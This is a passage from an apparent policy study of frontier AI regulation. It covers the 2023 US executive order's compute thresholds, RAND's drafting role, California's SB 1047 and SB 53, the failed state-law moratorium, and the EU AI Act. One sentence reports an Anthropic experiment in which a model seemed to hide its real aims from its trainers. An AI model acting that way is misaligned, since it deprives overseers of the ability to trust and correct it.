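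These rules did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. Before NIST issued its guidance, a company that had not tested its model for biological weapons risks had no results to report.

The order covered general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that posed a serious risk to security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. A company cannot easily tell before training whether a model will fit this description, because it doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. The order therefore set interim triggers that companies could calculate.

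| What a company had to report | Interim trigger |
|---|---|
| A general AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections between machines |

A cluster just large enough to require reporting could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full capacity, or in about a month at 40% of capacity.

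The order also told Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models.

### Why training compute could go into a rule

Officials could use a compute threshold because researchers had spent years measuring how AI models improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reviews this work. Researchers had found scaling laws, which show that a model's errors fall fairly smoothly as developers add training calculation, data and parameters. Useful abilities are less predictable. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped once training used around 2 × 10^22 operations. This is a reason to examine the largest models most closely, since they are the most likely to have new abilities.

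Training compute also has practical advantages for people drafting a rule. A company can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it afterwards. It is expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would therefore need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 operations.

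The choice of threshold depends mostly on how many companies a government wants to deal with, and the research did not determine it. The order's threshold was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, so it left out every model known at the time. Others had proposed 10^27. The European Union later chose 10^25, which covers GPT-4.

The order is a good example of foundational research becoming useful years later. In 2018, for instance, one analysis used data from OpenAI to estimate how long training compute could keep growing at its recent pace. Nobody was drafting a rule on the subject at the time. The witnesses of 2023 could use such findings at short notice because other people had already produced them.

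### What RAND contributed

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a large part in the order. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) later published a letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican, summarising Politico's findings. According to the letter, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting rules. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. A few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped draft it.

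Both descriptions could be accurate, since officials may have received long drafts and then rewritten them. The White House has not published the successive versions of the order, which would show how much of RAND's wording was kept. It is also unclear whether officials approached RAND or RAND offered to help.

In his letter of 13 September 2024, Cruz accused RAND of having an "outsized role" in an order that he said would let officials control speech and protect established AI companies. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks, and that Matheny belonged to the trust that oversees Anthropic and to the board of Horizon, which places fellows in government. The Daily Beast, which is not a conservative publication, put Open Philanthropy's funding at $25 million in *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*.

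RAND's funding and Matheny's positions are documented, but they do not show that donors decided what RAND advised. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic, so Open Philanthropy did have a financial connection to the industry, though a less direct one than Cruz claimed. The reporting rules offer little support for the charge of censorship, because they gave officials information about models but no power over what the models could output.

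Cruz also wrote that the order had captured all six proposals in Alstott's testimony. The two texts allow a direct comparison.

| Alstott's proposal, September 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large training runs | Owners report them. Commerce is to propose checks on foreign cloud customers |
| Developers protect models above 10^26 operations from theft | Developers report what protection they have |
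| Independent assessors examine these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report their own test results |
| Companies and agencies share safety problems under a legal safe harbour | Companies report to the government, with no safe harbour in the reporting rules |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of machines that make it check their customers | The White House writes a screening framework, and research funders require grant recipients to use sellers that follow it |
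| Sellers screen all DNA above a set length for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers screening, but the order sets no length |

The order dealt with most of the subjects Alstott had raised, but Cruz exaggerated. It usually required companies to report information where Alstott wanted them to take precautions, and it left out the power to hold back an unsafe model. It also set its threshold for clusters in operations per second, whereas Alstott had suggested about 10,000 advanced chips as an example. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in a format common in training, so 10,000 of them would reach 10^19, a tenth of the order's threshold. Somebody had changed RAND's public proposals considerably before Biden signed the order.

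The shared figure of 10^26 is evidence of influence, but it is not conclusive. It is a round number just above the compute used to train the largest known models, and other people had proposed it. If RAND was already sending drafts by September, the testimony and the order may both reflect the same conversations, and an official could have suggested the figure to Alstott. Politico's reporting on the drafts is stronger evidence of influence than the shared figure.

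Further records reported by the Washington Examiner in April 2026 show that Matheny, while at the White House, recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan replied that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and had taken instructions only from Biden and his senior staff. The records help explain how the people behind the chip controls reached the White House, but they do not establish how much of the 2023 order RAND wrote.

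### What ended and what survived

President Trump revoked the order, along with many others, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than fifteen months. Three days later, he issued a second order requiring agencies to review everything they had done under the first and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

| Part of the 2023 order | What happened to it |
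|---|---|
| Reports on powerful models and large clusters | The requirement ended. Commerce had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but had not completed it |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Commerce had proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not completed it |
| Government work on testing AI models | Continued, with a narrower purpose, at the renamed AI Safety Institute |
| DNA screening | Reappeared in Trump's AI Action Plan, but is still not compulsory |
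| The threshold of 10^26 operations | California used it in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and in SB 53, which became law in 2025 |

Biden's Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST to do much of the testing. Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. According to The Daily Signal, he said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." He still wanted the centre to evaluate commercial AI systems and keep them secure enough for national security.

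In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would evaluate some models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Nusca (2026), in *Trump’s AI policies sound oh so familiar*, wrote that the administration was close to adopting many of Biden's policies, though more for immediate national security than from fear of human extinction. The following month Trump signed his own order on frontier models. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* describes the order as voluntary.

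By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed Trump's campaign to replace the term AI with "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix discusses in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026) that the centre's staff were answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

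The institute probably survived because the new administration could use its staff and methods for other purposes. The reporting rules were harder to adapt. They placed a duty on companies, and the administration had little reason to keep it because it had promised fewer burdens on AI developers.

### How the threshold aged

The order gives a partial test of Ball's argument that a fixed compute threshold soon covers either too many models or too few.

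The threshold of 10^26 operations did not cover too many models while the order was in force, because none had crossed it, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. Compute for leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest model would have passed the threshold about 12 to 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which discusses the order's revocation, still found no known model above it. Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 3 exceeded the threshold, but xAI released that model in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so an earlier model may have crossed the threshold without outsiders noticing.

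The threshold therefore applied mainly to companies' plans. This was still useful, because the order required companies to report before training as well as after it. But it means the order provides almost no experience of how such a rule works once several finished models exceed the threshold.

Meanwhile, developers were learning to do more with less compute. The law journal article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training compute every nine months. On that basis, a developer in January 2025 could have matched a 10^26 model from October 2023 with about 3 × 10^25 operations. By December 2026, about 6 × 10^24 would be enough, less than a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Some improvements made after the main training run have more effect than a twentyfold increase in compute.

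The wording of a compute threshold determines how much of the training after the main stage counts towards it. Most estimates of training compute include only the final run of the main stage. The EU counts everything a developer does to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning. Biden's order defined an "operation" but didn't specify which stages of training to count, and this omission mattered more as developers put more effort into the later stages.

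The order's drafters expected the threshold to become outdated. They called the figures interim and told the Commerce Department to replace them and then update them regularly. But Commerce took more than ten months to propose its permanent reporting rule, and the order ended before the department finished, so only the interim figure ever applied. Experts could supply a workable number within weeks, but agencies needed far longer to build a procedure for revising it. A legislature that adopts the number has to create its own procedure. The article recommends using any threshold as a first filter for closer examination, because compute alone does not show how dangerous a model is.

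### Whether the backlash brought the order down

Critics attacked the people behind the order from the start. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported in December that the House science committee had written to NIST with concerns about research from groups like RAND. The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) objected to the appointment of Paul Christiano as head of AI safety at the institute. It called him a leader of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, and whose donors fund much AI safety work.

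RAND presents itself as nonpartisan, which made these attacks easier. Its undisclosed part in drafting the order looked worse when journalists revealed it than the same role would have for a group that campaigns openly. Cruz complained about who had helped to write the order and whom it would benefit, not about how quickly the White House had written it.

The links probably did not decide the order's fate. The Republican Party's platform of July 2024, two months before Cruz's letter, had already promised to repeal the order, which it said held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. In *Trump's tech and science policy chief* (Mathews, 2025), Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accuses the Biden administration of leading with a "spirit of fear". This disagreement about how to govern technology would have remained even if Open Philanthropy had never funded RAND.

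The policies and institutions Trump kept also count against the donor explanation. If links to Open Philanthropy had determined what he abolished, the AI Safety Institute and the chip export controls would have been obvious targets. The institute had drawn some of the most personal criticism over effective altruism, and former CSET staff had designed the controls, yet his administration kept the institute and most of the controls. The Washington Examiner writes that the administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", but that describes only the worldwide licensing system of January 2025.

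Trump would therefore very likely have revoked the order whoever had drafted it. The links seem to have affected people and organisations more than the policy. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the administration had dropped a plan for a former Anthropic employee to direct CAISI. In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) was still using funding links against groups that warn about AI.

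A law would have been much harder to remove than an order. Cruz's letter quotes a RAND paper from April 2024 warning that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and urging Congress to consider more permanent legislation. Four senators, including the Republican Mitt Romney, had proposed a framework that would have required licences for models above a compute threshold, but Congress did not pass it. In October 2023 the realistic alternative to an order was probably no federal rule. Anyone advising the White House also knew the date of the next presidential election, and could see that the reporting rules might last only about fifteen months.

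By comparison, RAND's advice took little effort. Alstott's six proposals fill about a page. They helped shape an order that gave the government some early information about powerful models, and state law adopted the figure of 10^26. But the advice also led Cruz to give RAND two weeks to explain its role in detail, name everyone who had worked on the order and list its relevant federal grants and contracts since January 2021. RAND runs four research centres for the federal government and could presumably spare the staff. A ten-person organisation would find such a letter much harder to answer, unless it had already kept dated copies of its advice and published its funding.

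## Reacting to live bills in California, Congress and the European Union

The threshold of 10^26 operations outlived the executive order because California legislators put it into two bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Between those dates, Congress considered stopping states from enforcing such laws, and European Union officials were turning the AI Act into detailed duties for developers of the largest models. Small organisations tried to influence decisions in all three places, sometimes with only days to respond.

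### SB 1047 and the veto

In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill, meaning it asks a legislator to introduce the bill and usually helps write it. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced in February 2024.

Inside Global Tech noted at the time that the bill drew on concepts from the 2023 executive order. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), uses the order's thresholds for both models and computing clusters. But the order only called for companies to provide information, whereas the bill would have made them responsible for preventing harm.

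Before training a model above the threshold, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's Attorney General could have sued.

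By then, legislators had narrowed the bill. An earlier version, analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, also covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. The final text dropped this test and covered only models that both exceeded the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. The change protected smaller companies, but it made the definition more vulnerable to Ball's objection that compute thresholds become outdated. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the $100 million one.

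Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reports that the bill drew intense lobbying because, without a federal law, it would in practice have set a national standard. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, the bill worried prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, who did not want to antagonise the industry. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected, as quoted in The Hill, that its focus on the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

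That cannot have been his whole reason, because he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. The bigger difference is that SB 53 contains no duty of reasonable care and no ban on release.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. After the veto, they promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working on AI safety legislation. Encode and Economic Security California Action later sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project.

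### The governor's expert report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics and policy experts to advise the state. One of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, had publicly opposed the bill. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles and endorses no bill. The group had about nine months, so it relied mostly on existing research and cited more than 140 works.

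They agree with Ball that early choices are hard to reverse, but conclude that governments should act while a policy window is open. Their main example is the internet, whose designers built it for a small, trusted community. Researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines connected to the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as businesses and the public came to depend on the network.

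The example is a good argument for building in security early, but weaker evidence of a missed window in Kingdon's sense. Bommasani and colleagues do not identify a moment when officials had both a workable proposal and the political support to adopt it, and the 1980s look like a window mainly in hindsight, now that we know what the internet became.

Their chapters on design were more useful to someone drafting a bill. They list four decisions that legislators have to make about an incident reporting system: which events count, what a report contains, who must report, and who receives the reports. They recommend starting with a narrow list of harms and making reports compulsory for developers and voluntary for users.

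Bommasani and colleagues also compare four ways to decide which companies a rule covers: the developer's size, the cost of the model (including its training compute), its results on safety tests, and its impact, such as the number of people who use it. Test results and impact are closer to what legislators care about, but nobody knows them before the model exists. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, as would the law journal article on compute thresholds.

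The group received just over 60 comments on its draft, far fewer than the White House received on its AI Action Plan. A careful comment from a small organisation therefore had a much better chance of getting attention. Researchers from GovAI and CSET were among the experts who reviewed the draft. Some commenters complained that it did not define "incident" precisely, and others complained that few outside evaluators were ready to do the work it recommended.

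### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The table compares the two bills with the advice that came between them.

| Subject | SB 1047, passed in 2024 | Expert report, June 2025 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Use compute only as a first filter, and avoid general measures of company size | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million a year |
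| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Be open about risks and safety practices | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | A ban is not among the eight principles | No ban |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audits | Third-party evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
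| Incidents | Developers report to the Attorney General | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The public may report too |
| Updating the threshold | A state agency, with a new board's approval | Let officials change both the number and the measure | A state department sends recommendations to the legislature each year |

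SB 53 follows the advice closely on incident reports, less closely on thresholds, and hardly at all on independent checks. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that general measures of company size could miss small but important developers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. SB 53 still uses revenue, but only to decide how much a developer above the compute threshold must disclose.

The Senate approved SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, about three weeks before the final report. At that stage the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener added the transparency duties in July, and Encode AI announced that these duties drew on the experts' recommendations.

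Companies and trade associations then won a series of concessions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Another late change reduced the detail companies had to provide, which Gizmodo, citing Politico, attributes partly to the technology industry.

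The final amendments are dated 5 September. The committee considered them on 11 September, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate gave its final approval two days later, by 29 votes to 8. An organisation that needed two weeks to comment on the amendments would have been too late. Even the sponsors' letter in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) was out of date, because it praises the Attorney General's power to update the definitions, a power the amendments had removed. Lists of supporters are also poor evidence of who worked on a bill. The same document lists the Center for AI Policy as a supporter, although that group had nearly run out of money by May.

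Much of SB 53 came from SB 1047, including the compute threshold, the public computing cluster, and early versions of the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The coalition behind SB 1047 also came out of that effort knowing the subject and what the governor would refuse. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) fairly describes the law as the end of a multi-year campaign, since the last eight days of amendments and votes followed 19 months of work.

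The sponsors lost the duty of care and the ban on release when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. But the veto also led him to choose his own experts, which probably made it harder for him to reject a bill based on their advice. Those experts contributed fewer new ideas than their prominence suggests, since SB 1047 already contained versions of most of what SB 53 took from them. They gave legislators a respectable reason to adopt the ideas, and the sponsors' letter quoted them repeatedly. This fits Rich's account of research as late ammunition, although the advice on incident reports also came early enough to shape the text.

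Other changes made the second bill easier to pass. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and that several companies had warned of growing risks from their own systems. The largest developers had already promised to publish safety plans, so the bill mostly required them to keep those promises. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* stressed that the bill created no new liability for harm. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Tech Policy Press found it had broader support than SB 1047.

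These developments were hard to predict. After the veto, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, expected lawmakers to focus on consumer protection laws like Colorado's.

### The attempt to bar state AI laws

SB 53 might have had little effect if Congress had acted differently that summer. On 11 May 2025, House Republicans published a section of their budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Overriding state laws with a federal law is called preemption. AI companies had complained about the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules, and supporters of the moratorium also feared that one large state could set rules for the whole country. The House passed the bill on 22 May by a single vote, and at least one member who voted for it later said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

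On 16 May, five days after the text of the proposal appeared, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing it. More than 260 state legislators did the same in early June, as did 17 Republican governors at the end of the month. Child safety groups, musicians, trade unions and AI safety groups, including Encode, also campaigned against the proposal.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for federal broadband money, partly because Senate rules keep non-budget matters out of budget bills. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians, and on 29 June she negotiated a five-year version with him. Critics attacked the compromise, and she abandoned it the next day. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, 51 days after it first appeared.

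The campaigners had the usual advantage of defending existing policy, and the budget bill gave them several more. They only had to defeat one section of a bill that was mostly about taxes and spending, and the bill's supporters could drop that section without losing anything they cared about more. Republican leaders needed almost all of their 53 senators. They lost three on the final vote that day and needed the vice president to break a tie, so another dispute could have defeated the bill. The campaigners also did not have to agree on what AI rules should contain, so a governor who wanted light regulation and a union that wanted strict regulation could both ask for the section to be removed.

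The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed preemption. Once Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium was going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. This looks like the rush of support that Baumgartner and colleagues describe. It is hard to say how much AI policy groups contributed. The attorneys general and governors had their own laws to defend and established ways of writing jointly to Congress. A small organisation could supply facts and put people in touch, but 17 governors from the president's party carried more weight with Republican senators than any think tank.

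Two weeks before the Senate vote, Bommasani and colleagues published an account of an earlier case of preemption, in which weak federal tobacco rules blocked stronger state rules. The comparison was useful to anyone defending state laws, though there is no sign that it changed any senator's mind.

Campaigners had won the states more time in 2025, but they had to keep campaigning because supporters of preemption soon tried again. Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill in late 2025, but gave up in December. President Trump then issued an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so states kept theirs unless a court ruled against them. MultiState suggested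 that coordination between states could make their laws harder to challenge. By December 2026, according to Transformer, the three major federal proposals on frontier AI would all have left stronger state laws in place.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems into risk categories by intended purpose, such as selecting job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose because they can write, translate, program and do much else.

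Kai Zenner, who advised a member of the European Parliament during the AI Act negotiations, uses a hypothetical example in *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness* to explain a gap in the Act's original design. OpenAI supplies a model, the German software company SAP builds a recruitment tool on it, and the city of Hamburg uses the tool to hire staff. The original design would have placed the duties on SAP and Hamburg, although neither would know enough about OpenAI's model to meet them. Zenner thought this would free large American companies from regulation while exposing their European customers to heavy fines.

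Some outside groups noticed the gap early. In its 2021 response to the Commission, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked for the Act to cover general-purpose systems. This was reactive work, but the institute could do it only because it had already thought about where AI was heading. The release of ChatGPT later made the institute's argument much easier to understand.

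| Date | Text | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | None |
| December 2022 | Position of the Council, which represents national governments | Some high-risk duties, with the details left to the Commission |
| June 2023 | Position of the European Parliament | Duties for all "foundation models", including risk reduction and documentation |
| December 2023 | Provisional agreement | Documentation for most models, and testing and risk reduction for the most capable |
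| July 2025 | Code of Practice | Detailed measures that companies can follow to show they comply |

The agreement presumes that a model belongs in the most capable group if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect them from cyberattacks.

### The retreat of late 2023

The final rules were weaker than Parliament's version. Wang (2025) attributes this to lobbying by European companies in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University. Wang finds that until June 2023, EU legislators resisted heavy lobbying from large American technology companies and made the text stricter. Then Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany began lobbying too. They had access to their own governments, officials trusted their technical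 claims, and they could argue that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on foreign technology. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties.

Mistral was only months old, but one of its advisers was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. He was a prepared person of the kind Dafoe recommends, although Mistral used him to resist regulation. France, Germany and Italy also had unusual power in the Council, where blocking a law takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. The three have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more country.

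Zenner's list of models supports part of Wang's explanation. None of the 11 models that he thought the strictest rules would probably have covered in 2023 came from a company based in the EU. A two-tier system therefore spared European developers the heaviest duties, at least at first. But the list would look the same if legislators had simply wanted to regulate the most powerful models. The governments may also have reached their position for their own economic reasons and welcomed companies that agreed with them.

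In 2023, AI safety groups lost much of what the European Parliament had offered in June, but they kept binding duties for the most capable models, which three large governments had tried to remove. The result was still a gain over the 2021 proposal, which contained no such duties.

### Whose arguments survived

*What Survives Legalisation* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, provides some evidence on the Act as a whole. Lake studied the position papers that organisations sent to the Commission in 2020 during its consultation on a discussion paper that preceded the Act. Of 440 papers, 326 were suitable for analysis. Lake wrote rules that assigned sentences to themes, such as innovation, fundamental rights or the design of regulation, and gave more weight to explicit demands. The rules picked out about 9% of the sentences. He then sorted the papers into six groups with similar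 priorities and measured how closely each group's mix of themes matched the Commission's discussion paper and the final Act.

All six groups matched the Act less closely than they had matched the discussion paper. The match fell least for the group that wrote mainly about standards, certification, risk assessment and oversight. It fell most for the groups that stressed innovation or the burden on business, even though companies and trade associations made up about 70% of the group that stressed the burden. Groups concerned with rights were in between, and their demands lasted better where legislators could turn them into a prohibition or a duty of human oversight.

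Lake does not claim that the first group persuaded anyone. A law has to specify who must do what and who will check, so it will resemble papers about procedures even if no official read them. The consultation also took place before the debate on general-purpose models, and the method compares the subjects that texts cover, not the positions they take. Much of a law can be about oversight even if it exempts most companies from it. Lake and Wang can therefore both be right, because the Act's overall emphasis could differ from what companies wanted and still include the exemption that mattered most to them.

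Officials can copy, amend or reject specific wording, such as a requirement that a developer report a specified kind of incident to a named authority within 15 days. If an organisation comments only that "AI should be accountable", officials have to invent the rule themselves.

### The Code of Practice and the delays

The Act left most of the detail on general-purpose models to the Code of Practice. The Commission's AI Office began the drafting in September 2024. Independent experts led the work, with nearly 1,000 participants. The Office published the first draft on 14 November and gave participants two weeks to comment, the same notice the committee gives in the opening example.

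The final Code came out on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers that sign it agree to write a safety framework, test for risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Wiener's office pointed out that developers send their detailed plans to EU officials in private, whereas SB 53 requires less detail but makes companies publish it.

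The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, although legislators had added them late. The older rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, fell behind schedule. King & Spalding's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports that the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and that the technical standards companies needed were still unfinished. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in most cases from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal was still awaiting adoption in April 2026.

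King & Spalding, a law firm writing for companies outside the EU, accuses the EU of "legislating by hypothesis". The criticism is partly fair, because the Act relied on methods that nobody had developed, as Reuel and colleagues had warned. Zenner also noted that the bodies that write product standards had little experience with fundamental rights. The general-purpose rules were easier to put into practice because they covered a handful of companies, most of which had already written safety frameworks. An expert group could turn those frameworks into a code in ten months, while the high-risk rules needed authorities in 27 countries and standards for many industries.

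### When a quick answer was enough

Reacting quickly was enough only in Congress, where opponents only had to agree to delete a provision. In California and Brussels, advocates who wanted a new legal duty needed wording for it, and much of that wording came from work that had begun before anyone asked for comments.

The safety framework is the clearest example. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, urged companies to decide in advance which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards or stop development. Anthropic published a policy of this kind that September, and 16 companies made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The EU put the idea into its Code in July 2025, and California made it law two months later, about two years after Anthropic published its policy. Companies could hardly call the duty impossible when they had already accepted it, but the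 resulting rules required little more than existing practice.

Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Anka Reuel helped lead the drafting of the Code. Bengio and Anderljung also reviewed the California draft, and Reuel helped write it. Reuel had studied the missing technical tools before she did either. This supports Dafoe's emphasis on people, but it also means a mistake by a few experts could end up in the rules of both California and the EU.

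Opponents of regulation prepared too, and they were often most effective near the end of the process, when few outsiders could follow the details. Mistral helped change national governments' positions in the last months of a negotiation that had lasted more than two years. California's trade associations got independent audits removed from SB 53 in its final weeks. Advocates who put all their effort into getting a bill introduced may have nobody available to defend its text at that stage.

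SB 53 forbids companies from making false statements about how they follow their safety frameworks, but without the audit clause the state has no independent auditor to check those statements. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff for its work under the law. In September 2025, researchers halfway through the opening example's year-long study of how a regulator could check such reports would have had eight days to save the audit clause, too few to finish the study. If they had drafted a narrower clause before the amendments appeared, they could have offered that instead. It might have had auditors check only whether a company had carried out the tests it described.

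## Whether a crisis opens a window by itself

California passed SB 53 without a disaster to prompt it, but many people in AI policy think stronger rules will need one. They point to aviation, where much of the safety regime followed a string of crashes, and to nuclear power, where much of it followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They expect a shocking event to persuade officials better than years of meetings could, so they think an organisation should write proposals beforehand and rely on the event to create the political will.

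Segerie, the head of CeSIA, thinks an event changes policy only if officials already know what it means. He borrows three conditions from the campaigner Holly Elmore. People must already believe that such an event would show that AI is dangerous, they must recognise it quickly, and the next step must be obvious. AI safety researchers had broadly agreed, for example, that they would want to halt development if they caught a model hiding its real aims from its trainers. When Anthropic published an experiment in which a model seemed to do this, experts spent the next few days arguing about whether it was the warning they had meant.

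Both sides want proposals ready in advance. They disagree about whether officials need preparing too.

### Which disasters changed policy

In *After Disaster*, the American political scientist Thomas Birkland examined what happens to policy after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition of a focusing event covers potential as well as actual harm, provided the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. The announcement of a dangerous AI capability could therefore qualify before anyone is harmed.

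Birkland's (2005) lecture on the same research, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, lists 16 laws, programmes and studies that followed earthquakes, most of them in California. The table gives some examples.

| Earthquake | What followed |
|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | A California law on safer school buildings, the same year |
| Alaska, 1964 | A large scientific study and the first ideas for a national earthquake policy |
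| San Fernando, 1971 | California laws on mapping faults and protecting hospitals, 1972 and 1973 |
| Several, including Alaska | A national programme to reduce earthquake hazards, 1977 |
| Mexico City, 1985 | Two California laws, 1986 |
| Northridge, 1994 | A California programme to strengthen or replace hospitals, the same year |

By contrast, Birkland found only one hurricane that had as much influence on state policy. Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 and exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes. Florida tightened its code and set up a fund to cover catastrophic losses. Congress did not create a national programme for wind hazards until 2004, 27 years after the one for earthquakes.

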